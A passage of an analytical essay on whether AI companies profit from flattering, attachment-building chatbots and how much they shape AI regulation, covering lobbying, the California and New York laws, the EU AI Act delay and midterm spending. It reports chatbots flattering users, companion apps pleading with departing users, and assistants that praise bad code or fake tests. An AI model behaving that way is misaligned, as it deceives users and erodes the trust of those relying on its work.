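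Users of the flattering chatbot came closer than users of the neutral one to treating it as equal to friends and family as a source of advice. The gap between the chatbot and friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. Users of the flattering chatbot were also less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 points versus 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

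Both effects are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one with the flattering chatbot would be less satisfied with their social life about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. But the chatbots in the study kept no memory of past conversations, and users of the flattering one still felt better understood as the weeks passed. A commercial assistant with a memory might have a stronger effect.

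In another of their studies, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep using, 54.6 per cent chose the flatterer, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that gave people the chatbot they picked would therefore end up offering a flatterer.

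The evidence on loneliness is more mixed. Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavy use might have made them lonely, or lonely people might have used it more.

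*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. However, a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed anything as small as what Ibrahim and colleagues found.

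Some users may be both less lonely and more dependent. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who scored lower on loneliness and higher on problematic use. These people get something they value from the product, which would also make it hard for them to leave.

Companionship is a small part of what most people do with ChatGPT. Researchers from OpenAI and Harvard classified about 1.1 million conversations in 2025 and found that 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Both figures come from the company, and users can become attached through conversations about homework or recipes. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that ChatGPT sells today because users become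 dependent on it.

### Advertising in assistants

Advertising could change that, because it makes each extra conversation more valuable. OpenAI published its advertising rules in January 2026, before it began showing ads to American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. Under these rules, ads must not influence ChatGPT's answers, and advertisers can't see conversations. OpenAI also promised not to show ads to users it believes are under 18, or next to sensitive topics such as mental health.

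OpenAI's most relevant promise is that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Outsiders can check whether an advertisement appears beside a conversation about depression, but they can't see which measures OpenAI uses to choose between two versions of a model. A company that doesn't optimise for time spent can also still reward its staff for bringing people back every day. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who resigned from OpenAI over the advertisements, expected the first ones to follow the rules but worried that later ones would not.

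Advertising was still only about 2 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in August, too little to explain much of what the company does. If that share reached 30 per cent, keeping the promise about time spent would become expensive.

Meta fits Varoufakis's account more closely. Since December 2025, in many countries, it has used what people tell its assistant to choose the advertisements and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking may see advertisements for boots. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about subjects such as health or religion for this. The friendly assistant helps Meta sell access to its users, which is how cloud rent is supposed to work.

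Anthropic promised in February to keep Claude free of advertisements, partly because advertising would give the company an incentive to maximise engagement. The promise costs Anthropic fairly little, since most of its revenue comes from businesses, but it removes one such incentive.

### Warmth, withdrawals and business customers

One fair reply to the critics is that people like warmth. A widower who enjoys telling a chatbot about his day isn't necessarily a victim, and a cold assistant might be worse at persuading a frightened person to see a doctor. But people can sincerely prefer a product before they notice its drawbacks. In the experiment, participants chose the flattering chatbot after a few minutes, while the harm to their social satisfaction appeared over three weeks.

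Companies also point out that they change products when problems emerge. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update and promised to let concerns about a model's personality block a release. Character.AI said it barred minors in October 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. These were real changes, and barring minors must have lost Character.AI users. Most came after a lawsuit or a scandal, however, so they are better evidence that public pressure works than of what the companies would have done without it.

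The strongest reply to the claim that profit rewards flattering chatbots is that AI companies also sell to businesses. Businesses have little use for a chatbot that praises bad code or fakes its tests, so flattery loses sales. This protects teenagers only if the company doesn't train a separate, warmer model for consumers.

### Aim or side effect

The evidence supports both explanations, for different companies. Companion apps that plead with departing users are designed for attachment. The reported complaint at Meta about boring chatbots suggests the same motive, but the report relies on two unnamed people. The flattery in OpenAI's update began as a side effect of training on approval, and OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than testers' doubts when it decided to release the update. Its later goal for daily users suggests that it wanted people to return often, but there is no good evidence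 yet that it wanted them to be unable to leave.

Varoufakis's argument depends on that last step, which hardly anyone has measured. Researchers could pay regular users of one chatbot to switch to a rival for a month, and test whether people with long, intimate chat histories demand more money than people who mostly ask for recipes. A large difference that lasted past the first week would be evidence that attachment locks people in. Character.AI's bankruptcy is a reason to doubt that attachment reliably makes a company rich, since few products have had users who were more attached.

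## Company influence over the rules

Even if markets neglect some of the harm from AI, a legislature can forbid it or make companies pay for it. Premise 5 is that laws don't do this enough. That could be true because legislators are slow, or because they sincerely think AI needs few rules. Critics of technofeudalism usually go further and argue that the companies keep the rules weak, a claim that needs separate evidence.

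### Lobbyists, jobs and expertise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review of official disclosures by the watchdog group POGO. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same months, the most of any large technology company. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending in the first half of the year to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years.

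The $7.5 million is a tiny sum for the three companies, about one dollar for every $19,000 they took in during their latest quarters. Lobbying can be cheap and still work, but the totals don't show what a company asked for. Anthropic, for example, outspends OpenAI and generally asks for more regulation.

People also move between the companies and the government. Fortune reported in November that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as Army Secretary. A company may want former officials for their knowledge or their contacts. Either way, officials who hope for a similar job have a reason not to upset companies that might hire them.

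Governments also depend on the companies for expertise. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) points out that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. A government that can't build a leading model has to get much of its information about such models from the companies that develop them.

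### California and New York

California's first attempt at a safety law for the largest models, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law about disclosure that Anthropic had endorsed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already made similar commitments to the federal government or in Europe.

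SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Legislators dropped a proposed requirement for outside audits. Developers may be able to meet the incident-reporting requirement by following an equivalent federal rule, which is part of what OpenAI wanted. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes. A fine of that size hardly changes λ, the share of the damage that a developer pays for, so the law has to work mainly through publicity.

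New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). She signed the final version in March 2026.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | developers that spent over $100 million on computing for a model | developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
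| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | forbidden | no such ban |
| Fines | up to $10 million, then $30 million | up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New oversight office | no | yes |

Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law. Hochul may also have wanted the two states' rules to match, which is a reasonable aim. But New York could have matched California's paperwork requirements and kept the ban on dangerous releases, the only provision that could have forced a company to delay one.

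Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments kept the core disclosure duties and created a New York office to supervise them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The attempt to override the states

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. OpenAI asked for this in March 2025, arguing that differing state rules would hold American companies back in competition with China. Anthropic opposed the version that came closest to passing, a ten-year ban on state AI rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill that July.

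Republican lawmakers tried again in November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but they failed again. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws in December. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

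In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years in return for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

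The companies that wanted Congress to override the state laws failed repeatedly, even with the president's support. But the deadlock that protected those laws also held up the federal audits, so companies that want few rules can avoid federal ones as long as Congress passes nothing.

### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

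Companies got most of the delay they wanted. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date for rules on certain high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year the whole Act will apply.

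The amendments also made some rules stricter. They expanded restrictions on nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act is too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

The delay was a victory for business, but it mostly affected rules about harms other than the catastrophes that AI safety researchers fear. The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which require developers to assess and reduce severe risks, had applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus left them in place. The delay also had a legitimate reason, since the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late.

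### Money in the midterms

American law lets committees called super PACs spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, the largest network, supports light regulation and a single national standard. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million.

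Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions more to a connected non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections. An AI safety campaigner told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but these donations show that this is false.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's spending may have frightened other legislators, but it made little difference to where the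 winner of that seat stood on AI safety.

The table combines Sataua's figures with those of White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Money from groups favouring light rules | Money from groups favouring stronger rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | | Flint lost |
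| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (primary) | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th district | | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (primary) | Marques lost |

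*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that both sides backed Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. The results therefore show little about whether voters wanted AI regulated, but they do show that the industry can't simply buy a contested seat. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The spending could still work in other ways. Only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, by Sledge's count in late October, and Leading the Future's general-election money went mostly to safe seats. Money for a candidate who is certain to win can't change the result, but it can buy goodwill. White thinks the committees spend it partly for that reason and partly to improve their record of wins. Researchers could check by comparing the votes of legislators who received the money with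 those of similar legislators who didn't.

### The charge that safety rules shut out rivals

Andreessen argued in 2023 that some chief executives wanted AI regulation because it would create a cartel protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. David Sacks made the same charge against Anthropic in 2025. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he has a commercial interest too, but regulation can protect large companies in the way he describes. If a safety law cost every developer $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but less than 0.01 per cent for Anthropic at its present size.

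The state laws avoid most of this problem through their thresholds. They cover only companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties begin at $500 million of revenue, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach 10²⁶. At $2 an hour, that would cost nearly $140 million, more than very small developers can afford. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only build applications on other developers' models fall outside both of the law's categories. The federal draft also did not apply to most of them, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

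If anything, the revenue threshold is too lenient on new rivals, because a start-up that had raised $10 billion but had no revenue could train an extremely dangerous model and still avoid the heaviest duties.

The companies' own positions don't fit the charge very well either. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, and Brockman pays for campaigns against state rules, although leading companies would be expected to support safety rules that protected them. Anthropic is the exception, but its support for SB 53 is poor evidence of a plot, since the law puts its heaviest duties on Anthropic and spares smaller competitors. The charge would be much stronger against a licence to train large models or a limit on how fast all companies can develop AI. Developers of open-weight models would also struggle to comply with any rule requiring them to withdraw a dangerous model, because they can't recall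 copies people have already downloaded.

### Whether the companies command the state

Morozov and Durand debated whether the technology owners at Trump's inauguration had captured the state or were submitting to it. Capture fits Durand's account of technofeudalism better, while submission fits better with Morozov's view that the owners' companies are ordinary capitalist firms.

AI companies and their leaders gave millions of dollars to Trump's inauguration, and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry got clear returns in influence over policy. But the donations alone don't show whether the companies were paying for favours or for protection. Cases where the government and a company want different things are more useful evidence.

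In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and Trump ordered federal agencies to drop its products. A government controlled by AI companies would be unlikely to punish one of the largest. Durand could answer that the government favoured other companies over Anthropic, since OpenAI took the business within hours. But OpenAI got it by reaching terms with the Pentagon, so the government still looks like the stronger party.

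On regulation, the president and most of the companies wanted much the same thing. He backed the override, and the White House Accord left the companies to police themselves. He could have done this because the companies commanded him or because he already agreed with them. The government's conduct in 2026 therefore points to submission on military matters, but on safety rules it is consistent with either submission or capture. The override's failure in Congress counts against any simple version of capture, because companies that commanded the government should have been able to get rid of two state laws.

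### Influence, ideology and China

Company influence explains the details of AI rules better than the lack of rules. The RAISE Act lost its ban on dangerous releases after the industry pressed for changes, and Europe delayed its rules after a request from business. The lack of federal rules has other plausible causes. According to POGO, Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it this year, and deadlock would have killed many of them even without lobbying. Many Republicans also oppose regulation on principle, although nearly all of the party's senators voted to keep state AI laws in July 2025.

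Fear of China is harder to separate from company influence. Chesterman writes that governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage. An official could reach that view without meeting a lobbyist. But OpenAI used the same fear to argue for the override, and a company gains whenever officials believe that safety rules help China. The fear would probably have weakened American rules even without company lobbying, though perhaps by less.

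Premise 5 holds in its modest form, because no American law discussed here requires a company to delay a dangerous model, whatever the reason such a law doesn't exist. The stronger claim, that the companies control the law, doesn't fit their defeats over the override and in the midterms.

The new Congress will offer a better test in 2027. If Democrats pass an audit bill and Trump vetoes it, ideology will be the better explanation for weak federal rules. If the bill dies in a committee whose Democratic members took money from Leading the Future, the critics will have a much stronger case.
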